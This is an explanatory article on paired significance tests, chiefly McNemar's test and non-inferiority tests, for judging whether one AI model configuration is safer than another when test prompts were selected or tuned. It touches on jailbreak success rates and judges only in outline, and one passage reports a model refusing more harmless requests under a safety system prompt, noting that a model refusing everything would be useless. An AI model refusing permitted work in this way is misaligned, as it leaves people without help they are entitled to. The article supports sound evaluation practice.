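# Paired significance tests for comparing the safety of two model configurations when the test prompts were selected or tuned

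## Two configurations, one set of prompts

A paired significance test compares two conditions on the same subjects. In AI evaluation, the subjects are prompts, the inputs sent to a language model. The conditions are two versions of a system, such as an older and a newer model, or one model with and without a safeguard. When each outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a response was unsafe, the usual choice is McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the prompts where the two versions had different outcomes.

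Many public safety claims are based on comparing a new model with an older one. In its 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production traffic and from human red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. To judge how broadly such a claim applies, a reader needs to know exactly what the two systems were, which prompts they received, who or what labelled the responses, and how the developer concluded from the counts that the new model was safer.

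### Configurations, prompts and judges

A configuration is everything that determines a system's behaviour in a test: the model weights (the numbers that training produces), the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message), the sampling settings and the filters. The same weights can give quite different answers under a different system prompt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers compare attack results, uses the word in much the same way, and its list of settings includes the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the output.

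Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, the safety document that accompanies the release, reports results for two configurations. One is the bare model without a system prompt, and the other is the model as it runs on the consumer site claude.ai. On single harmful requests, the bare model gave a harmless response 96.34% of the time, against 98.54% on claude.ai. The system prompt may not explain the whole difference, because the claude.ai figure covers only runs with "thinking" switched on, in which the model reasons before it answers, while the bare model's figure combines runs with thinking on and off.

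The old configuration is the baseline or earlier system, and the new configuration is the one being compared with it. Both receive the same prompt set, a fixed list of inputs. Some sets contain direct harmful requests; Anthropic's covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Other sets wrap the requests in attacks, often called jailbreaks, meant to get past a model's refusals.

A judge must then label each response safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person, a rule (for example, a search for refusal phrases) or another model. OpenAI used language models as graders in its safety tests for GPT-5. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate of an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Attacks that use languages with little training data had a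 mean success rate of 96.0% when the judge matched keywords, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model following detailed scoring instructions.

A configuration's unsafe rate is the share of prompts on which the judge labels its response unsafe. When the prompts are attacks, researchers call this the attack success rate. Given results like those of Nguyen and colleagues, an unsafe rate means little unless the reader knows which prompt set and judge produced it.

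### Why both configurations get the same prompts

Prompts differ greatly in how hard they are to handle safely. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model refused most of them more than 95% of the time, but they estimated a 0.9 probability that it refused at least one of the prompts less than 2% of the time. If a team gave the old configuration several prompts that are so rarely refused and the new configuration none, the new one would look safer only because of the prompts.

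Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the problem to an exam. If A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may just have been easier. The ten-point gap is stronger evidence that B is better if both take the same exam.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the gain in precision. With n prompts, the variance of the difference between two average scores (a measure of how much that difference would move from one sample of prompts to the next) is

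(Var(old) + Var(new) − 2 × Cov(old, new)) / n

The covariance, Cov(old, new), is positive when the two configurations tend to fail on the same prompts. It is zero when each configuration is tested on its own independently drawn prompts, so nothing is subtracted. Miller expects scores to correlate positively even between unrelated models, and so calls the variance reduction "free". Wang's figures suggest that pairing gives a useful but moderate gain when each model answers each question once. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach conventional significance in an unpaired comparison, and by about 8 in a paired one.

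Some safety studies already use paired comparisons. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a paper on a protective layer for AI agents, compares agents with and without the layer on the same frozen attack tasks and rejects an unpaired test as inappropriate for such data. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), an audit of models for scam endpoints in their output, uses McNemar's test to rank several models on one shared set of prompts.

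### A table of 400 prompts

Suppose a team runs an old and a new configuration once each on the same 400 prompts, and a judge labels all 800 responses. The results fit in a two-by-two table:

| | New configuration unsafe | New configuration safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old configuration unsafe** | 28 | 32 (b) | 60 |
| **Old configuration safe** | 12 (c) | 328 | 340 |
| **Total** | 40 | 360 | 400 |

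The old configuration has an unsafe rate of 60/400, or 15%, and the new one has a rate of 40/400, or 10%. The two get the same label on 356 prompts. The other 44 are discordant pairs, prompts on which exactly one configuration is unsafe. Only the old configuration is unsafe on b = 32 of them, and only the new one is unsafe on c = 12. The five-point improvement comes entirely from these 44 prompts, since (b − c)/400 = (32 − 12)/400 = 5%.

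The 28 shared failures also matter because they show how strongly the two configurations tend to fail on the same prompts. If the configurations failed independently, they would share about 6 failures (10% of 15% of 400). With 28, the covariance in Miller's formula cuts the variance of the difference roughly in half. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated gap, falls from 2.3 percentage points to 1.6. To get the same precision with separate prompt sets, the team would need about 810 prompts for each configuration.

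Real tables can be far more lopsided. Across 1,050 paired attack tasks, *EvoSafeHarness* reports 385 attacks that succeeded only without the protective layer and 11 that succeeded only with it.

### From these prompts to a target population

The 10% rate is certainly lower than the 15% rate on these 400 prompts, but hardly anyone cares about those prompts for their own sake. Wang mentions an exception, the driving test with a published list of questions, where the point is to know that list. Usually, though, evaluators want to draw a conclusion about a target population, meaning a wider set of prompts, real or hypothetical, such as all the harmful requests that users of a chat service will send next year. Miller makes this explicit by treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population.

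In *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for AI evaluation, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. Uncertainty about the broader figure is larger because it includes chance variation in which questions ended up in the benchmark. NIST notes that some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the broader population.

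Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with medicine. If 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one, those figures describe the patients in the trial. Saying that the treatment would help other patients is an inference from the trial to a population. Calling it superior is a further judgement, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost.

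"Safer" is a judgement of this last kind. A configuration that refused every request would have an unsafe rate of zero but be useless. Anthropic's figures show a mild version of this trade-off. Claude Opus 5 gave fewer harmful responses on claude.ai than the bare model did, but it also refused more benign requests (0.47% compared with 0.09%). A test on unsafe rates can at best support the inference about the population, and no amount of such data can settle whether a lower unsafe rate amounts to greater safety.

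### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that both configurations have the same unsafe rate in the target population and any gap in the table is due to chance. The p-value measures how poorly the data fit that claim. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued for the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

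The exact McNemar test on the 400 prompts gives a p-value of about 0.004. If the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions all held, 44 discordant pairs would split at least as unevenly as 32 to 12, in either direction, about four times in a thousand. The p-value is not the probability that the two configurations are equally safe, because its calculation assumes that they are.

The p-value also does not measure the size of an improvement. With 40,000 prompts and the same share of discordant pairs, a gap of half a percentage point would give nearly the same p-value as the five-point gap here.

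Evaluators commonly call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. At this threshold, if the null hypothesis is true, the test should reject it in no more than about one comparison in twenty. Such a rejection is a false positive. A false negative occurs when the test misses a real difference. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives 80% power as the convention for planning a study, which means a false-negative probability of 20%.

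If the population pattern matched the 400-prompt table, a test on 400 fresh prompts would have somewhat more than 80% power, while a test on 100 would have at most about 33%. So when a small evaluation shows no significant difference, it may have had little chance of detecting a real difference.

All of these guarantees depend on assumptions. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind its calculation at once, including the null hypothesis. Another of these assumptions is that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A very small p-value indicates that the assumptions, taken together, fit the data poorly, but it doesn't identify which one is responsible. The configurations may really differ, or the small p-value may result from how the team selected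 or tuned its prompts.

### Selection and tuning

Safety teams have good reason to collect the prompts that make systems fail and to repair those systems. Both practices can undermine a later significance test, in different ways.

Selection means using a configuration's results on prompts to decide which ones enter or stay in the test set. Suppose a team runs the old configuration on several thousand prompts, keeps the 400 that drew an unsafe response, and tries the new configuration on those. If the team reuses the original labels, the old configuration has an unsafe rate of 100% by construction and the new one cannot do worse. Similarly, OpenAI states in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that it built a set of challenging evaluations around cases its existing models were not yet handling ideally, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

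Prompts can also be selected after the runs. For one analysis, *Scam2Prompt* keeps only the 637 of 1,377 prompts that every model completed, to compare the models without the effect of their content filters. That comparison is reasonable, but which prompts remain depends on the behaviour of the models being compared.

Tuning means changing a configuration or the analysis based on results on the test prompts. It can happen even if the 400 prompts are a random sample. The team runs the new configuration, reads the failures, rewrites the system prompt, and repeats this until the failures disappear. The final unsafe rate then shows how well the rewritten system prompt fits these 400 prompts, and the rate may be higher on other prompts. Changing the judge after seeing the results is also tuning, because the judge is part of the analysis.

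Anthropic describes changing the claude.ai system prompt to address behaviours seen in its child-safety testing of the bare model. Developers should repair known weaknesses, and doing so creates a statistical problem only if the prompts that guided a repair are also used as evidence that it worked.

McNemar's test uses only the counts b and c. For counts of 32 and 12, it gives a p-value of 0.004 whether the team drew its 400 prompts at random, collected them from the old configuration's past failures, or spent a month adjusting the new configuration to them. Whether a small p-value shows that the new configuration is safer therefore depends on how the team chose the prompts and whether it tuned the configuration to them.

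## McNemar's test and what it tests

The test for the 400-prompt table comes from Quinn McNemar. *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) gives two formulas for judging whether two percentages from the same subjects differ, and points out that one of them is equivalent to a chi-square test.

### From equal unsafe rates to a fair coin

A prompt drawn from the target population can turn out in four ways. Both configurations may be unsafe on it, only the old one, only the new one, or neither. Write P_both, P_b and P_c for the probabilities of the first three. Then

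old unsafe rate = P_both + P_b

new unsafe rate = P_both + P_c

difference = P_b − P_c

Both unsafe rates include the probability that both configurations fail, so the rates are equal exactly when P_b equals P_c. In that case, a discordant pair is as likely to be a failure of the old configuration as of the new one.

Now take the b + c discordant pairs as given and look only at how they split. If the null hypothesis is true, each of them falls on either side with probability 1/2, like a fair coin. So b follows a binomial distribution, and with m = b + c discordant pairs the probability that exactly k of them count against the old configuration is

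P(b = k) = C(m, k) / 2^m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of m. For the running table, that means 44 tosses. The derivation assumes that each prompt is an independent draw from the population.

The null hypothesis concerns only the two overall rates. Suppose a new configuration stopped giving weapons advice on 30 prompts and started leaking private data on 30 others. Then b = c = 30 and the exact p-value is 1, even though the system's behaviour has changed on 60 prompts.

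### Exact, chi-square and mid-p versions

Statisticians compute p-values from the coin-toss argument in several ways. The exact version adds the binomial probabilities of the observed split and every more lopsided one, then doubles the sum to cover both directions.

The chi-square version replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. Under the null hypothesis b has mean m/2 and variance m/4, so

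z = (b − m/2) / √(m/4) = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Squaring z gives McNemar's statistic, (b − c)² / (b + c), which approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For the running table it is 20²/44 = 9.09. A continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring, because counts change in whole steps.

The mid-p version starts from the exact p-value but counts only half the probability of the split that actually occurred. The four versions give these results for b = 32 and c = 12:

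| Version | Calculation | Two-sided p | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | binomial probability of 12 or fewer out of 44 | 0.0037 | 0.0018 |
| Mid-p | exact, less half the probability of exactly 12 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |
| Chi-square | (b − c)² / (b + c) = 9.09 | 0.0026 | 0.0013 |
| Continuity-corrected | (\|b − c\| − 1)² / (b + c) = 8.20 | 0.0042 | 0.0021 |

The choice between the chi-square and exact versions doesn't affect the conclusion here, but it can when the evidence is weaker. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe 161 myeloma patients whose response to treatment was recorded before and after a further course of therapy. The response improved in sixteen patients and worsened in six. The chi-square p-value is 0.033 and the exact p-value is 0.053, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

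The exact version of the test is conservative because a binomial count can take only a few values. With ten discordant pairs, a 9–1 split has a two-sided p-value of 0.021 and an 8–2 split has one of 0.109, so a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis only 2.1% of the time. With five or fewer discordant pairs, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.05.

Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version of McNemar's test gives a false positive at the 5% level, across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%, and the continuity-corrected test was slightly more conservative. The chi-square version exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, with a worst rate of 5.37%. The mid-p version stayed below 5% in every scenario and had nearly as much power as the chi-square version. Fagerland and colleagues therefore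 recommend the mid-p test for any situation, accept the chi-square test where small violations are tolerable, and advise against the exact and continuity-corrected tests.

That advice is probably too strict for large prompt sets, where the versions of the test differ less. Some evaluators will also prefer the exact test because its false-positive rate is guaranteed. A team should choose which version to use before seeing the counts.

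A two-sided test can find the new configuration either safer or less safe. A one-sided test looks for a difference in only one direction, and its p-value is half as large when the observed difference is in that direction. It suits a team with a single question, such as whether a cheaper version of a model has become worse. However, a one-sided test for improvement does not test whether a change did harm.

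### The size of the difference

To see how much safer the new configuration is, a reader needs the estimated difference and a confidence interval, a range built by a method that would capture the true difference in, say, 95% of repeated studies. The textbook interval for paired proportions, as given by Tango (1998), in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, is

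(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With n = 400, the estimated improvement is 5 percentage points plus or minus 3.2, or about 1.8 to 8.2 points. The true improvement could be quite small or more than half the old unsafe rate.

The expression under the square root comes from scoring each prompt +1 if only the old configuration is unsafe, −1 if only the new one is, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the difference in unsafe rates, and the variance of a single score is

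P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)²

In the running table, this is 0.11 − 0.0025 = 0.1075. Miller's covariance formula gives the same result, 0.1275 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.055 = 0.1075, because the more failures two configurations share, the fewer prompts are discordant.

An analyst who ignored the pairing would use the sum of the two variances, 0.2175, or a value close to it. The standard two-sample test on 60/400 and 40/400 gives z = 2.14 and a p-value of about 0.03, which is still below 0.05 but about twelve times the paired chi-square p-value from the same 800 responses.

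The 356 concordant prompts, on which the two configurations agree, leave the p-value untouched but fix the denominator of the difference. The same 32 and 12 would mean an improvement of half a percentage point among 4,000 prompts and of 20 points among 100. (An "exact unconditional" test, which Fagerland and colleagues also examined, does use the total number of pairs, but its p-values come out close to the mid-p ones.)

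### Why separate intervals are not enough

System cards often print an unsafe rate and a confidence interval for each model separately. A reader cannot compute the paired test from those figures because they don't show how many prompts both models failed.

Rates of 15% and 10% on 400 shared prompts fix b − c at 20, but b + c can lie anywhere from 20 to 100:

| Shared failures | b | c | Exact two-sided p |
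|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (the most possible) | 20 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| 28 (the running example) | 32 | 12 | 0.0037 |
| 0 (the fewest possible) | 60 | 40 | 0.057 |

The separate intervals are identical in all three cases. Wilson's method, a common choice for single percentages, gives 11.8% to 18.8% for the old configuration and 7.4% to 13.3% for the new one. Because these intervals overlap, a reader might conclude that the models do not differ, which would be badly wrong in the first case. Publishing b and c would let the reader tell which case applies.

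*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports both separate Wilson intervals and paired tests. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model whose step-by-step "thinking" users can switch on or off. The two configurations had the same weights and differed only in that switch. Turning thinking on raised the unsafe rate of final answers at every size, from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest. The increases were significant in the paired tests at the three smaller sizes.

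Their paired analysis also had missing outcomes, because a model sometimes produced no final answer. They compared the two modes only on prompts where both had answered, which changed the smallest model's increase from 5.7 to 6.2 points. Dropping incomplete pairs is normal practice, but it can bias the estimate. Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* that this happens if the chance of a missing outcome depends on what the outcome would have been. That would be true of a model that fails to finish mainly on the most dangerous requests.

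### Detecting a drop of a fraction of a point

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) is the most thorough application of McNemar's test to language models. It tests whether making a model cheaper to run has also made it less accurate, but the method applies directly to unsafe rates. A common way to cut running costs is quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Developers usually compare average scores before and after and judge by eye whether the loss is negligible.

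Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used a one-sided exact McNemar test instead. They ran variants of two instruction-tuned Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small 3.1 and an untuned Llama model on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, or 20,282 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Each benchmark yields its own table, so they combined the evidence in three ways. The pooled test adds up the discordant counts as though all questions formed one set. The "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the most extreme standardized decline and uses simulation to estimate how extreme the worst of six would be by chance. Fisher's method combines the six p-values. They counted a decline as significant if any of the three resulting p-values fell below 0.05.

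Two variants of the 8-billion-parameter model show what the test responds to. One stored weights and activations in an 8-bit format called FP8, and its score changed on 8.7% of the questions. It lost 1,095 questions that the original had answered correctly and gained 1,106, so there was no sign of a decline. The other used FP8 for the attention cache, the model's working memory of the text so far, and changed on 9.0%. It lost 1,241 and gained 1,042, a drop of 0.79 points with a pooled p-value of 0.00002. The amount of change was almost the same in both, and only the second was lopsided. (Some change is normal, since simply rerunning the original model altered 1.3% of the scores.)

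A third variant, with 8-bit weights, shows how pooling can hide a decline on one benchmark. Overall, it lost 577 questions and gained 549, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it lost 17 and gained 4, and the other two tests gave p-values of about 0.01. A safety evaluation that pools many kinds of harm could likewise miss a decline in one of them. In simulations, the pooled test was the most powerful when every benchmark got slightly worse, and the max drop test was the most powerful when only one did.

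The paper's headline result is a detected drop of just 0.3 points. Out of 20,282 questions, the 70-billion-parameter model with the FP8 cache lost 453 correct answers and gained 395. The pooled p-value was 0.025 and the max drop p-value 0.046, while Fisher's method gave 0.076. This is much weaker evidence than for the other declines. A two-sided pooled test would give 0.0502 and just miss the 0.05 threshold. Counting a decline if any of three tests rejects also raises the false positive rate above 5%, and with 17 variants tested, one borderline result is about what chance would produce. The study does show that a paired test on about 20,000 questions can detect differences of this size. The unpaired standard error would be far too large, by a factor of about 2.2 for typical figures according to Kübler and colleagues.

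They also show algebraically that deleting concordant questions does not change the test's power, so they suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Few safety test sets contain 20,000 prompts, so a team should work out in advance what its set can detect. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the calculation. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the required number of prompts is

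N = 7.85 × (variance of the paired score) / (difference)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve cut-offs for the significance level and the power. If the population matched the running table, the team would need 7.85 × 0.1075/0.05², or about 338 prompts. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest difference that a prompt set of a given size can reliably detect. For 400 prompts with this variance, that difference is 4.6 points.

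The number of prompts needed depends heavily on how often the configurations disagree. If they disagreed on 20% of prompts instead of 11%, detecting a five-point difference would take about 620 prompts. Detecting a 2.5-point difference with 11% disagreement would take about 1,370. The number is also large when unsafe rates are already low. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take roughly 1,600 prompts if the new configuration failed only where the old one had failed, and about 4,700 if their failures were independent.

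Kotawala checked the formula on public leaderboard data by repeatedly drawing samples of the prescribed size for three pairs of models. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws, close to the target. Across 40 comparisons among five models, the paired formula required fewer prompts than Miller's unpaired formula, by a median factor of 2.15.

Many power calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, and a user may try to convert the result for a paired test by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two models' scores. This can give too small a sample. With accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the right number is 1,028 prompts, but three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala tried, including the popular program G*Power, lead to 515. These calculators give the number for each of two groups, and the shortcut leaves out the second group's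 share of the variance. A team that made this mistake would have only about half the prompts it needed, though Kotawala does not claim that published evaluations have made it.

By this formula, 11 of the 40 comparisons from existing leaderboards involved a gap too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power, including every gap of two points or less. One was a gap of 0.46 points between Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 everyday-reasoning questions. The chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would have required about 20,000 questions.

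### When the difference is not significant

A large p-value from McNemar's test does not show that a model change preserved safety. Safety teams often hope to confirm that a model is as safe as it was before they compressed it, made it faster or trained it for a new skill.

Suppose a team compresses a model and compares it with the original on 400 prompts. Only the original is unsafe on b = 18 prompts, and only the compressed model is unsafe on c = 22. McNemar's statistic is 16/40 = 0.4, with a p-value of 0.53. The 95% interval for the change in the unsafe rate runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 4.1, so the data are compatible with no change but also with a rise that the team might find unacceptable. With fewer prompts the p-value would tend to be even larger, so a team that treated non-significance as proof of safety could reach that conclusion more easily by testing less.

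This mistake has a long history in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a paper on statistical methods for comparing hospitals, cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. Of these, 59 claimed equivalence based on a non-significant test for a difference.

AI evaluation papers sometimes describe non-significant results ambiguously. *Scam2Prompt* calls Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder "statistically indistinguishable" based on a McNemar statistic of 1.54, which is correct if read literally. But the comparison of Qwen3-Coder with DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 is also non-significant, with a statistic of 3.55 (p-value of about 0.06), and calling those two models equally safe would be hard to justify.

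### Non-inferiority and equivalence

To support a claim that safety is preserved, the team needs a non-inferiority test, which puts the burden of proof on that claim. The team first chooses a margin Δ, the largest rise in the unsafe rate that it would accept. It then tries to reject the null hypothesis that the new configuration is worse by Δ or more. An equivalence test is stricter because it also has to rule out an improvement as large as Δ, so it consists of two one-sided tests. *Tests for equivalence or non-inferiority for paired binary data* (Liu, Hsueh and colleagues, 2001) studies both kinds of test for comparing two medical diagnostic procedures.

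The standard paired version uses a method published by Nam, and Tango's confidence interval is built to agree with it, as Hengelbrock and colleagues explain. In the notation used here, Tango's statistic is

Z = (b − c + nΔ) / √(n × (2q − Δ(1 + Δ)))

where q estimates the probability that only the new configuration is unsafe, on the assumption that its unsafe rate really is higher by Δ. It is the larger solution of

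2n q² − (b + c + (2n − b + c)Δ) q + cΔ(1 + Δ) = 0

When the margin Δ is zero, q becomes (b + c)/2n and Z reduces to McNemar's statistic, (b − c)/√(b + c).

Suppose the team with the compressed model accepts a rise of up to 3 points. With b = 18, c = 22 and n = 400, Z is 1.24 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.11, so the team has not shown non-inferiority. To reach the same verdict from a confidence interval, the team needs the 90% interval, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. The textbook formula gives an interval from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.6 points, and the upper limit exceeds the 3-point margin.

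If the team had tested 1,600 prompts and found the same proportions, 72 against 88, Z would be 2.48 and the p-value 0.007. The upper end of the interval would be 2.3 points, and the team could claim non-inferiority at its margin. With very large samples, a configuration can be significantly less safe and still non-inferior. For example, counts of 450 and 550 in 10,000 prompts give a McNemar p-value of 0.002, but the rise is almost certainly below 2 points.

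Tango describes a comparison of two ways of disinfecting contact lenses in 44 patients. Both methods worked for 43 patients, and the other patient had a discordant result. The original analysis concluded from a p-value of 0.5 that the methods were equivalent, an inference Tango calls "not acceptable". His own test, with a margin of 10 points, gave a p-value of 0.044, so the data did support equivalence, but only barely and only for a generous margin.

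Even when two configurations receive the same label on every prompt, the team can claim non-inferiority under Tango's formula only if the number of prompts, n, exceeds 2.71 × (1 − Δ)/Δ, where Δ is the margin. A margin of 10 points requires 25 prompts, and a margin of 1 point requires 268.

The result depends heavily on the choice of margin. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how the presentation of search results affects AI agents, declares two conditions equivalent when the 90% interval for the paired difference lies within 5 points of zero, a margin it fixed before the main runs. The compressed model would pass this test on the original 400 prompts, since its interval runs from −1.6 to 3.6. But a 5-point margin is much looser in relative terms when the unsafe rate is low. It would allow a rise of a third for a model that is unsafe on 15% of prompts,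 and a sixfold increase for one that is unsafe on 1%.

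## What the prompts stand for and whether they are independent

Both the p-value of 0.004 for the 400-prompt table and the non-inferiority tests assume that the team drew its prompts independently and at random from the target population. A prompt's difference score is the +1, −1 or 0 it contributes to the estimated difference. Random sampling means that the expected score of a drawn prompt equals the true difference in unsafe rates, P_b − P_c. Independence means that the score on one prompt does not help to predict the score on another.

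If the prompts were not randomly sampled, the estimated difference can be wrong however many prompts the team runs. Dependence between prompts can still leave the estimate right on average, but it generally makes the usual standard error and p-value too small.

### Traffic samples, hand-written lists and known attacks

The p-value is easiest to interpret when the prompts are a random sample of user traffic. Suppose a team draws 400 requests at random from all those that a chat service's filter flagged as harmful last month. The null hypothesis is then that the two configurations have equal unsafe rates over all the flagged requests, and the conclusion applies only to requests that the filter flagged. Extending it to next year's traffic requires assuming that users will keep making similar requests.

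Whoever writes a prompt list by hand decides what goes in and in what proportions. XSTest, for example, has 450 prompts, and its writers deliberately matched harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes, as AIMS's *XSTest* page in a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks explains. For such a list, a p-value can refer only to the hypothetical population of prompts that the same people would have written if they had continued in the same way.

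The proportions matter most when a new configuration improves on some kinds of prompt and gets worse on others. Suppose half of the 400 prompts are direct requests, with b = 28 and c = 2, and half are role-play scenarios, with b = 4 and c = 10. The totals are still 32 and 12, so the p-value is still 0.004. But the unsafe rate fell by 13 percentage points on direct requests and rose by 3 points on role-play. If those differences held generally and role-play made up 90% of the harmful requests a service receives, the new configuration's unsafe rate would be 1.4 points higher than the old one's.

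A list of known attacks is even further from a random sample. Its compilers may have included every attack they could find, often because it had worked on an earlier model. Future attackers will look for whatever beats the new configuration, so their attacks will not resemble random draws from the same population. A team can validly report that the new configuration resists 20 more of 400 known attacks than the old one, but a p-value adds little to that statement.

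Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public safety sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with ordinary traffic. On a word-based scale, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to 9,089 real user queries. Kaur also points out that a type of request could be almost absent from the test but common in deployment, so even a perfect test result puts no limit on the unsafe rate in deployment without some assumption linking the two. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks might be much closer to real attack traffic, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such traffic.

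### When the prompt set is the population

A team may legitimately care about these 400 prompts themselves, perhaps because a regulator requires that exact list. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats the fixed set as the right target for reporting on a published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems.

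If each configuration always gave the same response to a prompt, and the judge always gave that response the same label, nothing would be random once the set was fixed. As Kotawala points out, the gap would be a known quantity and no hypothesis test would be needed. The full result would be that the new configuration is unsafe on 20 fewer prompts.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run would give different counts. McNemar's test can then address a narrower null hypothesis, that on every prompt in the set the two configurations are equally likely to respond unsafely. If that probability is p for a given prompt and the two responses are separate random draws, the chance that only the old configuration is unsafe is p(1 − p), and so is the chance that only the new one is. Each discordant pair is therefore equally likely to go either way, even if somebody picked the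 prompts by hand. A small p-value is evidence that the configurations behave differently on at least some of these prompts. It supports only the claim that the new configuration tends to be unsafe less often on this list.

If a claim covers only the prompts in the test set, the usual confidence interval is wider than it needs to be, because it allows for chance in which prompts entered the set. NIST shows this for individual models on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Intervals from the simple average and its standard error were much wider than those from a method designed for the fixed benchmark. The simple method was valid for the broader population of questions.

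Near-duplicate prompts do not weaken the fixed-list claim either, because the model generates each response separately. They become a problem when the team wants to generalise to requests outside the list.

### Which responses must be independent

McNemar's test allows the two responses to one prompt to depend on each other in any way, but it assumes that the difference scores of different prompts are independent.

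Prompt sets are often built in ways that break the independence assumption. An evaluator may insert 50 harmful requests into the same role-play template, and if the new configuration detects the template, its behaviour may change on all 50. Paraphrases and translations of one request have the same problem. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, consists of 250 problems in ten languages, and Miller found in 2024 that the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points when the calculation grouped the versions of each problem.

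The turns of a conversation are also dependent, because a model that has started to comply may well continue. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

For a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between difference scores within a group, which can be much lower than the correlation between raw responses. If ten wordings of a request are equally hard for both configurations, the raw results will be strongly correlated, but the difference scores may not be. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which reduced the 2,400 responses to an effective sample size of 407 for comparisons between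 prompts. But every model had answered every prompt, so grouping by prompt made comparisons between models more precise, and applying the same correction to those comparisons would have been a mistake.

### Forty requests in ten wordings

Suppose the 400 prompts are really 40 requests in 10 wordings each, and the difference scores of two wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.2. If σ² is the variance of one score, the total for a request has a variance made up of 10 individual variances and 90 covariances:

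10σ² + 90 × 0.2σ² = 28σ²

Ten independent prompts would give 10σ², so the variance is 2.8 times as large. In general, for groups of m prompts with correlation ρ, this ratio is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard error grows by a factor of 1.67, the square root of the design effect of 2.8. McNemar's z falls from 3.02 to 1.80, and the p-value rises from 0.003 to about 0.07. The 400 prompts provide as much information about the difference as 400/2.8, or 143, independent ones.

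With the same 400 prompts and a correlation of 0.2, the result depends heavily on how many distinct requests there are:

| Requests × wordings | Design effect | Effective prompts | z | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 1.0 | 400 | 3.02 | 0.003 |
| 100 × 4 | 1.6 | 250 | 2.38 | 0.02 |
| 40 × 10 | 2.8 | 143 | 1.80 | 0.07 |
| 10 × 40 | 8.8 | 45 | 1.02 | 0.31 |

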